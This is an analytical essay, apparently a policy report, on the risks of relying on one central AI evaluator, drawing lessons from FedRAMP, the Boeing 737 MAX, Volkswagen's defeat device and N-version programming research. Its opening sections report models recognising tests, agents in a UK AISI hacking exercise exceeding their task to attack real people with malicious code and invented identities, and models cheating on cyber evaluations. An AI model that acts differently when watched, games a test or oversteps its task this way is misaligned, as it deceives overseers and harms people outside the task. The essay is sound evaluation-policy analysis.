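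The evidence that evaluators' backgrounds matter is thin. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published documents on recent models list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. That might reflect different skills, but the two bodies also have different budgets and may have had different assignments. CAISI may also have found problems that the companies did not list.

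### Models that recognise a test

These blind spots would exist even if models behaved identically in tests and in ordinary use, but models are getting better at telling the two apart. Li and colleagues showed 12 models transcripts of both kinds and asked which was which. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three large American companies did better than its predecessors. Because the models were asked directly, these scores don't measure what they notice unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports traces of the same distinction in the internal activity of all six models it examined.

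It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In some of the earlier experiments that *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews, models that knew about a test behaved more safely, but in others the effect was small or varied from model to model. Li and colleagues add that a model might even behave worse in a test because it concludes that its actions have no real consequences.

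A clean test result is weaker evidence if the model recognised the test, even when nobody can show that this changed the result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. The paper calls such recognition the blind spot of any instrument that relies on behaviour. If so, separate evaluators share this blind spot too, unless some of them can examine the model's internals.

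A central evaluator may be easier for a model to recognise than a scattered group of evaluators. In April 2026, UK AISI described putting an open-source agent inside a closed-off environment on its research platform. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators. If most government testing runs on one platform, a model has only one set of clues to learn, and it may learn some of them from published descriptions in its training data. An agency that tries a model on its own letters would presumably give it fewer clues, but this is a guess, since nobody seems to have compared how models behave for a central evaluator and for the agencies it serves.

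### An assumption that went out of date

A UK AISI test went wrong in July 2026 because of an assumption about what models would do. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had given agents open internet access to download tools for a hacking exercise. In 10 of 122 runs, agents used that access to act against real people and organisations, 19 times in all. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a real software project and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. A maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence that harm resulted.

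The institute had judged the risk acceptable for earlier generations of models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. It became a blind spot as the models grew more capable. Mistakes in the set-up also contributed. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt made it seem that the agent could solve the exercise only by going beyond the intended task. This doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs agents did the same even though they had the instructions they needed.

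The exercise had no live monitoring designed to catch such behaviour. The institute's security team raised the alarm about three days after the behaviour began, when it noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine. That team belonged to the same body as the evaluators, but it was looking for something else and used different tools. The institute is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. By the end of September it had also published results from a new evaluation that simulates this type of attack.

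### One chain of command

If an evaluator finds a fault but is not allowed to report it, an agency that never hears about the fault is no better off than if the evaluator had missed it. When there is only one evaluator, a single instruction not to report a class of findings can keep them from everyone else.

In June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out Executive Order 14409, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing models and working with other agencies, so its findings may still reach some AI buyers. Publication didn't stop entirely either, since the joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared on NIST's website in July.

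The testing framework that the order called for is also not public. tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian article that draws on reporting by Axios, says that only developers and researchers who need them will get the criteria for which models the framework covers and the method for testing those models. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to produce key documents about it, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

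Some secrecy makes a test better. DualChem hides its questions from developers but tells the public what kind of questions they are. The framework does nearly the opposite, since developers can learn the method but most outside critics can't check it for gaps. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, it probably resembles evaluations that were already under way. If so, it may miss whatever they miss. Five Democratic senators have asked for a public framework set in law. Their letter, described in MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, makes a related but different complaint, about a "black-box" process for restricting access to models.

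CAISSI has moved closer to the White House. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials there. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

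Some critics fear that this will politicise decisions about cybersecurity and bioweapons, and that the center may alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more funding. More funding would help with several of the blind spots above, since it would pay for higher token limits and more kinds of test. Prominence matters because, as Transformer noted in July, nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies had any legal duty to listen to CAISI.

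There is no public evidence that anyone has changed one of the center's findings. If someone did, agencies that relied on the center alone would have no second result to compare with the altered one. The center has also largely stopped publishing the reports that outsiders could have checked.

The Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office shows how much one decision can weaken a central tester. After a memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the office lost about 74% of its staff and nearly 80% of its budget, according to Army Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). It has since withdrawn its reports from public view because, a defence official said, foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from them. That danger may well be real, but Congress and the public now have less information about which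 weapons work.

### When one body means one method

UK AISI is a single body that uses many methods. Its published work draws on simulated networks, attacks on safeguards, experiments on how AI persuades people, and close reading of what agents did during tests. It has also looked for ways its own results might mislead. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which a tally of passes and failures could easily hide.

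Varying the tests helps even when each one is incomplete. Suppose the evaluator has two sets of test documents, only one of which includes handwriting, and has time to run one set on each of the five document scrubbers that all leave in handwritten names. If it always uses the typed set, all five pass. If it tosses a coin each time, the chance that all five pass is one in 32, and the chance that it catches the fault by the second scrubber is three in four. It can then retest anything it has already passed. The blind spot becomes temporary, and the evaluator needs no extra staff or tests until it finds the fault.

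A central evaluator still has reasons to settle on one method. Agencies want to compare products, which is easiest when every product takes the same test. NIST's road map lists using the same data and metrics among its programme's advantages. A standard test is also easier to defend when a rejected vendor complains that a rival's test was less demanding. Some of the pressure towards a single method therefore comes from the qualities that make a central verdict useful.

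A central body can also leave agencies to write their own tests. NIST released draft guidance in August 2026 that, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), gives organisations a structured way to build their own evaluations and avoid one-size-fits-all tests. The benefits office could follow this guidance to write a test for omitted sentences. The draft might have its own gaps, but agencies with different needs would at least write much of the test content differently.

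Whether a single body is limited to a single method therefore depends on where the blind spot comes from. A central evaluator can change its questions, token limits and graders, and UK AISI has changed at least some of its methods after finding a problem. It can also hire people with different backgrounds, though that takes longer. It can't extend its own remit, force a developer to open up a closed model, or overrule the officials above it. Even if two teams inside CAISSI used entirely different tests, a single order to stop publishing would apply to both.

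## What happens when many bodies rely on one approval

An agency relies on a central verdict when it acts on that verdict instead of running its own check. Some reliance is desirable because it produces the savings from a central evaluator, but the third premise requires a great deal of it. The central evaluator's failure to catch a problem will spread to every agency and persist only if nearly all of them skip their own tests, run tests that overlook the same problem, or keep quiet about what they find.

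Suppose the central evaluator has approved a scrubber that fails to remove handwritten names, and 24 agencies are about to install it. Each agency has a one-in-ten chance of running its own test, and each test has an even chance of exposing the fault. Each agency then has a 5% chance of catching the fault, and the chance that at least one of the 24 catches it is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. If each agency has a one-in-fifty chance of testing, that figure drops to about 21%. Both figures assume that the agencies' tests succeed or fail independently and that an agency that finds the fault warns the rest.

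Nobody seems to have measured how often agencies retest AI systems that another body has passed. But governments have long relied on shared approvals for cloud software, airliners and diesel cars, and each arrangement has had at least one well-documented failure. Such a failure isn't necessarily evidence against having a single evaluator, because the evaluator may have had too few staff, used too narrow a test, or depended on the company whose product it was judging. More money might fix the first two problems without a second evaluator, and a second evaluator might not fix the third if it depended on the same company. These cases are also famous because they went wrong, so they can show how reliance on a shared approval fails but not how often.

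### Cloud services and FedRAMP

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), run by GSA, authorises cloud services, meaning software and storage that agencies use over the internet. Before the programme began in 2011, each agency vetted services for itself, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same federal requirements differently. FedRAMP was meant to let all agencies rely on one security review of each service.

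Congress wrote FedRAMP into law in December 2022. The U.S. Code's *Roles and responsibilities of agencies* (2023) requires an agency to presume that the security assessment behind a FedRAMP authorisation is adequate for its own decision to use the product. The agency must also reuse existing assessments as far as practicable, and if it finds them seriously deficient, it must record why. Each agency is still responsible for complying with federal information-security law, and its head can add requirements where there is a "demonstrable need" for them. Until the section expires in December 2027, the law favours relying on an existing assessment, and an agency that wants to repeat one has to justify it.

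Agencies mostly like the arrangement. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed 24 large agencies for its *Cloud Computing Security* (2019). Of the 23 that answered the question, 21 said that reusing authorisations from FedRAMP's joint board had reduced the cost of reviewing products. Eleven agencies thought the programme had made their data more secure, ten saw no change, and one thought its data were less secure because it had lost visibility and control over them. These are opinions rather than measurements. GAO later recommended that agencies consistently track the cost of sponsoring an authorisation, which suggests that nobody could reliably measure the saving.

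The same survey shows that most agencies did not rely solely on FedRAMP. Fifteen of the 24 used cloud services that FedRAMP had not authorised, and one used 90 such services. Officials at some agencies couldn't find an authorised product that met their needs. At least one agency said it had done its own check of its services against FedRAMP's requirements.

Agencies that did reuse an authorisation often neglected the part of the work it left to them. Providers and agencies share responsibility for cloud security, so a provider might protect the servers while the agency decides who may log in. GAO examined ten systems at four agencies and found that all ten had a document dividing up these responsibilities. But nine of the security plans lacked some required information, and only three systems had a full summary of the agency's own tests. GSA, which runs FedRAMP, had left out the results for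 17 security controls on one of its systems.

GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) examined eight systems at four other agencies and found that the agencies had fully monitored only three. Most had a monitoring plan, but they didn't always review their providers' reports. Neither sample represents the whole government, and the agencies might have been just as careless without FedRAMP. Still, these audits are better evidence for the third premise than the survey is, because they show what agencies did after someone else had approved the product.

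The best-documented FedRAMP failure concerns GCC High, a set of Microsoft services, including email and Teams, that handle sensitive government data. ProPublica reconstructed what happened in March 2026 from internal memos, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

The Justice Department was the first agency to adopt Microsoft's GCC High. An assessment firm that Microsoft had hired reviewed the product, and the department did its own evaluation. A senior official approved GCC High in early 2020, and the department deployed it soon after. That approval put the product on FedRAMP's public marketplace as "in process", and other agencies could use it while FedRAMP did its own review.

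FedRAMP's reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where it encrypted data moving between servers. Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out this detail. Over three years, the reviewers spent 480 hours and held 18 technical sessions without moving beyond the email service. In October 2023, a few months after Chinese hackers stole emails from a cheaper Microsoft government cloud that FedRAMP had authorised, the programme's interim director ended the review.

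A new director restarted FedRAMP's review of Microsoft's GCC High in 2024. The new team could examine only two of the product's many services and found fundamental problems, including with how promptly Microsoft fixed vulnerabilities. It reported a "lack of confidence" in its ability to judge the system's overall security. FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024, with a cover report warning of unknown risks. The reason the team gave in its written summary was that a refusal would have affected the agencies already using the product.

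Microsoft disputes much of this. Its liaison with the government told ProPublica that no standard existed for the diagrams the reviewers wanted. Microsoft also describes repeated exchanges with reviewers as normal for a cloud service of this size and points out that agencies can read the complete security package.

FedRAMP's reviewers reported their doubts, so strictly speaking they did not miss anything, nor has anyone shown that the encryption was faulty. The problem was that agencies had relied on the Justice Department's approval and the marketplace listing before FedRAMP reached its verdict, and their reliance made a negative verdict too disruptive to issue. The five premises do not cover this danger. A central evaluator can find a problem and still be unable to act on it because so many agencies would have to give up the product at once, whereas an agency that reviewed GCC High only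 for itself would have had to consider only its own deployment.

Microsoft's use of engineers in China to service its government cloud was also missed, even though the Justice Department barred anyone but US citizens from helping to maintain its systems without a waiver. The security plan Microsoft gave the department didn't mention these engineers. A department employee told ProPublica that Justice officials learned of the arrangement from reporters, but Microsoft says it had told Justice officials before 2020. After the reporting, Microsoft announced that it would stop the practice for the Defense Department, and ProPublica later quoted a company statement promising similar steps for other government customers.

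Four separate organisations (two assessment firms, the Justice Department and FedRAMP) examined GCC High, so the lack of a second evaluator can't explain either problem. Dependence on Microsoft explains much more, because all four got their information about the product's inner workings from the company. Vendors also choose and pay their assessors, as bond issuers do with credit rating agencies. A former reviewer told ProPublica that both firms had privately admitted they could hardly get what they needed for a proper assessment. One of the firms, Kratos, denies that it would ever approve a product it couldn't fully vet.

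FedRAMP's weakness also played a part. Its reviewers saw clearly what was missing but couldn't make Microsoft supply it. The programme's small staff had also fallen behind demand, which is why agencies such as the Justice Department were doing the first review themselves. It now has about two dozen employees and a $10 million budget, its lowest in a decade.

The risk spread because agencies could reuse a single approval, which also let everyone involved treat the decision as someone else's. GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP's job is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies the information to decide. Many agencies lack the staff to make that decision, so they take FedRAMP's authorisation to mean that the service is secure enough.

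FedRAMP has changed since then, though not in response to this case alone. A White House memorandum of July 2024 called for rigorous reviews and, according to FedRAMP (2022), effectively created a new programme under the old name. In March 2025 GSA announced a further overhaul, FedRAMP 20x, in which cloud providers will continuously produce security data that software can check. Agencies are due to move to it by September 2027. Better data should make it easier for agencies to do their own reviews, but agency staff will still have to do them.

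### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators rely on one another under formal agreements. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designed in the United States, and foreign regulators then validate the certificate, which takes much less work than repeating the certification. The FAA certified the 737-8, the first of Boeing's MAX series, in March 2017. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validated it the same month.

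EASA concentrated on the features it knew were new, such as the engines, the electronically controlled spoilers on the wings and the cockpit displays. It paid much less attention to the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moves the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), nobody had adequately pointed MCAS out to the agency as new or critical.

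MCAS took its readings from a single sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it quickly, but many pilots didn't know that MCAS existed (EASA, 2020).

On 29 October 2018, a 737-8 flown by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia with 189 people on board. Nine days later, the FAA ordered airlines to add emergency procedures to the flight manual. EASA endorsed the order the same day. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737-8 crashed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, bringing the total deaths to 346. EASA grounded the aircraft on 12 March and the FAA followed on 13 March.

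The FAA then invited specialists from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to join its own staff in reviewing how it had certified the flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports that during development, Boeing changed MCAS from a relatively benign system into a much more aggressive one without consistently updating the safety documents. MCAS was also removed from the draft manual for flight crews, so the FAA board that assesses pilot training was not fully aware of it.

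The review found that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had too few specialists on the project, and that some of its engineers had limited experience of key parts of the aircraft. The office had delegated a high percentage of approvals to Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf, and the reviewers heard of signs that these employees were under undue pressure. The FAA knew so little about MCAS that it could not independently judge whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. Most aviation authorities delegate approvals, and the review considered this safe if the regulator stays closely involved.

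The effect of the other regulators' reliance is harder to judge. The best evidence comes from Brazil, whose aviation regulator, ANAC, evaluates every new foreign model before it can operate in the country. In an evaluation published in January 2018, nine months before the first crash, its specialists identified the differences between the MAX and earlier 737s and asked that pilots be trained on MCAS, according to ANAC (2019). Airlines had to show that pilots had received this training before they could fly the aircraft in Brazil.

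A regulator that did its own review noticed the system that others had overlooked. But ANAC doesn't claim to have found the flaw in the sensor arrangement, and its training requirement covered only operations in Brazil, where a single airline, Gol, flew the model. A separate evaluator's discovery does little for everyone else if it leads only to a local rule. That October, EASA validated a second MAX model, using its earlier work on the first.

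Separate evaluators might also have shared some of the FAA's assumptions. Certification guidance allowed pilots about three seconds to react to certain malfunctions. The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced this figure to a time decades ago when crews watched the autopilot constantly, and cited a NASA study in which working airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected the event. One test of whether pilots could handle a misplaced stabiliser let it move for three seconds at 0.2 degrees per second. MCAS moved it at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would have moved about a third further in the same time.

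Another shared assumption was the rule for modified aircraft, which allows a manufacturer to certify the unchanged parts of an old design under older standards. The reviewers concluded that the FAA had followed this process and that it worked for individual changes but did not adequately address the combined effect of many changes. Because the rule is harmonised between countries, another regulator could have applied it just as correctly and reached the same result.

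After the second crash, EASA stopped relying on the FAA to this extent. About 20 of its experts worked on the MAX for about 20 months. AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) reported that EASA's director, Patrick Ky, said the agency had done its own flight and simulator tests instead of leaving them to others. But for one type of failure, EASA relied partly on other authorities' tests because the pandemic limited access to Boeing's simulator.

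EASA describes several findings that went beyond MCAS:

- Damage to one bundle of wires could have moved the stabiliser without any command from the crew. Existing wiring rules should have ruled this out during the original certification. Boeing had to separate the wires.
- Some failures played out differently in EASA's simulator sessions than Boeing's documents predicted, though EASA judged none of them unsafe.
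- Boeing had not suitably tested how sensor failures would affect certain high-precision approaches. EASA ran its own simulations, was not fully satisfied and banned those approaches for the MAX.
- Boeing's evidence did not justify its assumption that pilots would notice certain autopilot problems within half a second. EASA assumed one second instead, which raised the lowest height at which pilots may use the autopilot.

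EASA also allowed crews to switch off a false stall warning that shakes the control column, because the shaking added to an already excessive workload. EASA's *AD 2021-0039* (2021), the order that let the aircraft fly again, records that EASA did not adopt the FAA's equivalent order. After the first crash, EASA had endorsed an earlier FAA order within hours.

These findings are good evidence that a separate review can be worthwhile, but they don't show how much the FAA would have missed alone. The two regulators worked closely together and eventually required identical changes to the aircraft, including the wiring. They differed mainly over the stall warning and the high-precision approaches. EASA also knew by then that two aircraft had crashed and why. It didn't have that knowledge in 2017, so Brazil's earlier evaluation is the fairer test of what an independent review can find.

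The MAX therefore supports all three explanations, but not equally. The FAA's weak oversight and its dependence on Boeing explain why the first evaluator failed. Other regulators' reliance on the FAA explains why most of them didn't make up for that failure. Ky told the European Parliament that EASA had been reducing its involvement in FAA-approved projects and would reverse that trend, including for aircraft from Canada and Brazil, according to The National's *Europe pledges closer scrutiny of future US jets*.

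The earlier trend had been reasonable. Christopher Hart, who chaired the joint review, pointed out that airliners had averaged about one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide over five years. A regulator that repeated all of the FAA's work would have spent heavily and found very little in most years.

### Diesel cars on the road

Before selling a diesel car in the United States, a manufacturer must show that the car's exhaust meets legal limits. The standard test takes place in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds that every manufacturer knows in advance. Buyers and city governments then assume that a car that passed also meets the limits on the road.

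In 2012 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, began looking for clean diesel cars after European tests found high on-road emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of harmful pollutants. According to Thiruvengadam (2019), the ICCT hoped to use cars sold in America to show European lawmakers that low emissions were feasible. It hired a team at West Virginia University. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) recall that the team proposed a budget of about $194,000 with several options and received about $69,000.

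*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports road tests of three diesel cars fitted with portable measuring equipment. The team drove the cars over five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and mountain roads. California's air regulator also ran two of the cars through the official test cycle at its own laboratory. The legal limit for NOx was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

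| | On the road, compared with the limit | On the laboratory cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Car A | 15 to 35 times | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit |
| Car B | 5 to 20 times | 0.016 g/km, less than 40% of the limit |
| Car C | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the hilly route | Not tested |

The driving conditions don't explain a gap this large. The laboratory cycle includes a cold start, while the road tests began with warm engines, which normally produce less NOx. That difference should have made the road results lower. Car B also averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. It stayed below the limit on flat stretches at a steady speed, so it could have passed a short motorway test.

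Thompson and colleagues accused nobody of cheating and limited their conclusions to the three cars. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two high emitters as Volkswagens. There was a voluntary recall in December 2014. On 3 September 2015, almost 16 months after the university's report, Volkswagen engineers admitted to California's regulator that they had used a "defeat device", software that recognised the laboratory test and made the emission controls work properly only during it.

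A second evaluator using the same test would have been useless here. California's laboratory was run by the state rather than the federal government, had competent staff and measured the exhaust accurately, yet the two Volkswagens passed its test. The university team exposed them with a different method, which it could apply on a small budget because it didn't need Volkswagen's cooperation.

It is fair to call the approval weak only if that means the test was narrow, rather than that the work was poor. The approval depended on the company in an unusual way, because it assumed that the car would behave on the road much as it did on the test rollers, and Volkswagen knew that this was false.

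Deliberate cheating doesn't account for the whole gap between laboratory and road emissions. NASA Earth Observatory (2017) reported a study in which light-duty diesels emitted about 2.3 times the NOx limit on average. The study estimated that excess NOx from diesel vehicles, including lorries and buses, caused 38,000 premature deaths in 2015. *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-duty Diesel Passenger Cars* (Besch, Chalagalla and Carder) found that 2015 Jeeps emitted 4 to 8 times the American standard in urban and rural driving, and Ram pickups up to about 25 times on motorways. We can't tell from a ratio alone whether engineers wrote software to detect the test or merely tuned the engine to do well on it, but the exhaust is just as harmful to breathe either way.

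Some officials knew about the problem before the diesel emissions scandal. ICCT (2014) gathered on-road data from 15 diesel cars over 97 trips. Most of the European data came from members of a European Commission working group that was already preparing to add on-road tests to the approval process. A known blind spot can evidently last for years while officials work out a better test.

### How far the likeness to AI testing goes

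Of the three, FedRAMP is the most like a central AI evaluator. It serves the same agencies, and many AI products reach them as cloud services, so they may already rely on FedRAMP for part of an AI system's security. But no law tells agencies to presume that CAISI's findings are adequate, and OMB's rules require them to test high-impact uses themselves, so the third premise is weaker for AI today than for cloud software. It would be much stronger if Congress copied FedRAMP's presumption of adequacy into a law on AI evaluation, because GAO's audits suggest that many agencies would not do all the work still left to them.

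The two kinds of product also differ in what a customer can see. Nobody can tell from using an email service whether it encrypts messages at every step, so an agency without Microsoft's diagrams had little choice but to trust somebody else. A benefits office, however, can compare a model's summaries with the original letters and notice that a sentence about a claimant's partner is missing. Local retesting can catch such faults without the vendor's help, but it is much less likely to catch a backdoor. For backdoors, agencies would depend on the central verdict about as heavily as they do for encryption.

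Volkswagen's diesel cars resemble AI models that can tell a test from ordinary use, but Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognised the laboratory and could eventually admit to it. A model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so an honest developer might have nothing to admit. AI behaviour is also harder to measure. NOx has a unit and a legal limit, so the West Virginia team could report that a car emitted 15 times the legal limit, but there is no agreed unit or limit for how much a model flatters its users.

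Approved products can also change. MCAS became more aggressive during a certification programme of about five years, and even then the paperwork was not kept up to date. AI suppliers can alter a model much faster. Even if a supplier reports the change, as GSA's contract clause requires, an agency relying on an old verdict has to notice the report and work out whether the verdict still holds.

Reliance on a faulty AI approval could last longer than reliance on the MAX's certificate did, because fewer people would have a reason to question the approval. Air crashes are hard to overlook. Investigators recovered the Lion Air flight recorder within days, and regulators grounded the MAX within three days of the second crash. By contrast, an omitted sentence in a benefits letter leads to a wrong payment, which the claimant may put down to a clerk's mistake or never question. The exhaust fumes were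 more like the wrong payment, since people breathed them for years without knowing that the cars were breaking the limit.

Outsiders corrected the approval in the diesel case and revealed the foreign engineers in the cloud case. Anyone could get a Volkswagen, so the university team needed only the right instruments, while the reporters who examined GCC High needed leaked documents and inside sources. Many AI models are sold publicly, so researchers can test them much as the university team tested cars. They can't test a model this way if it runs only on the Pentagon's classified networks or if a supplier has modified it for one agency. For those systems, the government's own evaluators may be the only people who can discover that the first approval was wrong.

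## Whether separate evaluators make different mistakes

The fourth premise is that separate evaluators would miss different things. In its strictest form, their misses are statistically independent. Software engineers tested that assumption on programmers in the 1980s, and researchers have since tested it on AI models. It failed in both cases, though by very different amounts.

A government that adds evaluators gets redundancy, which means more than one check on the same system, but not necessarily diversity, which means checks that differ in method, staff, tools or assumptions. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) illustrates the difference with a long calculation. Repeating it in exactly the same way adds redundancy, but there is more reason to trust the result if a colleague has worked it out differently.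 Two agencies that run the same typed test documents through a scrubber are repeating the same check. Even if they have separate bosses, both will miss the scrubber's failure to remove handwritten names.

### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

N-version programming is a way to make software more reliable. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the output that most of them agree on. If the teams' mistakes are independent, the majority output of three good programs will almost never be wrong. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and reports that people are experimenting with multiple versions again now that AI makes programs cheap to write.

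*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, because a common set might have filtered out the faults that the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new cases and checked the answers against a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

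Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million tests. If they had failed independently at these rates, two or more would be expected to fail on the same test about 126 times, but this happened 1,255 times. The gap was far wider for three or more programs, which failed together on 704 tests when the expected number was less than one. On two tests, eight of the 27 programs failed.

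Programs written thousands of miles apart still failed on the same tests. One of the Virginia programs failed 323 times, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of those tests too. Some of the shared mistakes are easy to understand. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but can give the wrong answer once the computer has rounded the numbers. The student with the most experience of real-time programming made several of the same mistakes as other students.

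The experiment showed that these programs did not fail independently, but a second program would still have been very useful. The published counts imply that two programs chosen at random both failed on about 13 tests in a million, roughly 35 times as many as independence predicts. A single program failed on about 700 in a million, so a second program would have got about 98% of those tests right. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that groups of three programs voting together were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups did worse than some single programs. Several evaluators can therefore be worth having even if their mistakes are not independent, provided those mistakes overlap as little as they did here.

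### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students objected that the experiment had not tested N-version programming properly. They thought the problem was too small, the testing was inadequate and the student programmers had worked too casually. They said a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to their own study, in which six teams wrote flight-control software in six programming languages. Those programs contained 82 known faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

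Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because a voting system compares answers, and two programs with different faults can both be wrong on the same input. Many of the coincident failures in their own experiment came from faults in seemingly unrelated parts of the programs. They also found no evidence that the UCLA group had tested for independence. A NASA-led team did test for it, on 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected independence. This account comes from one side of the dispute, but Littlewood and colleagues likewise refer to later experiments with similar results.

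In the UCLA study, testing after acceptance uncovered five more faults, two of them identical, which is less reassuring than the paper suggested. The sample is tiny, but it fits Knight and Leveson's suspicion that shared faults tend to survive testing because the people who write the tests are prone to the same mistakes. The scrubber's fault would survive in this way if neither the vendor nor the evaluator had thought about handwriting.

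The two groups also disagreed about how much to tell the teams. Knight and Leveson had described only what the program must do. UCLA's 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which Knight and Leveson thought left the teams little room to differ. Detailed federal guidance could similarly make evaluators' tests more alike, even as it prevented careless errors.

Keeping teams apart can also make some mistakes harder to catch. Airbus used diverse software in its A320 airliner, but Boeing decided against it for the 777. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing rejected it because separation would have restricted communication between software engineers and system engineers, and that communication helps catch mistakes in the requirements.

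### Why strangers make the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already offered an explanation that requires no contact between the teams. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. For each input, they considered what share of the programmers who might have taken the job would write a program that fails on it. Later writers call this the difficulty function. For evaluators, the difficulty of a fault is the share of possible evaluators that would miss it.

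Suppose that four-fifths of the faults in document scrubbers are easy to find and one-fifth are hard:

| | Easy faults | Hard faults | All faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of faults | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Chance that one evaluator misses the fault | 5% | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that two evaluators both miss it | 0.25% | 64% | 13% |

Each evaluator misses 20% of faults overall, and both miss 13%, even though neither influences the other. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 4%. Each has an 80% chance of missing any particular hard fault, whatever the other does. But nobody knows beforehand which faults are hard, so a miss by the first evaluator is evidence that the fault is hard, and it raises the chance that the second will also miss it from 20% to 65%.

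Eckhardt and Lee proved that the chance of a double miss is the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of the difficulty, which measures how much difficulty varies between faults. In the example, that is 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. Misses are independent only if every fault is equally hard to find, which is rarely true. The varying-difficulty model that fitted the nine AI judges so well is based on the same reasoning.

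If the chance of failure varies even a little between inputs, a calculation that assumes independence can be badly wrong. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, each program fails on about two inputs in 10,000. A majority vote among five programs then cuts failures by a factor of about 100, but if the programs failed independently, the factor would be more than 100,000. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 programs, whereas five would be enough under independence. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* describes a similar effect in hardware, where the chance of failure varies with the operating environment.

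Buying different tools removes only part of the overlap in what reviewers miss. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume in their model that two reviewers who share no components have uncorrelated misses, but they acknowledge that real reviewers of this kind would still miss the same hard cases.

### Methods that struggle with different faults

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that an input that is hard for one team is hard for all of them. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) considered teams that deliberately use different methods, so that an input that is hard for one team may be easy for another. They showed that such teams can in theory fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

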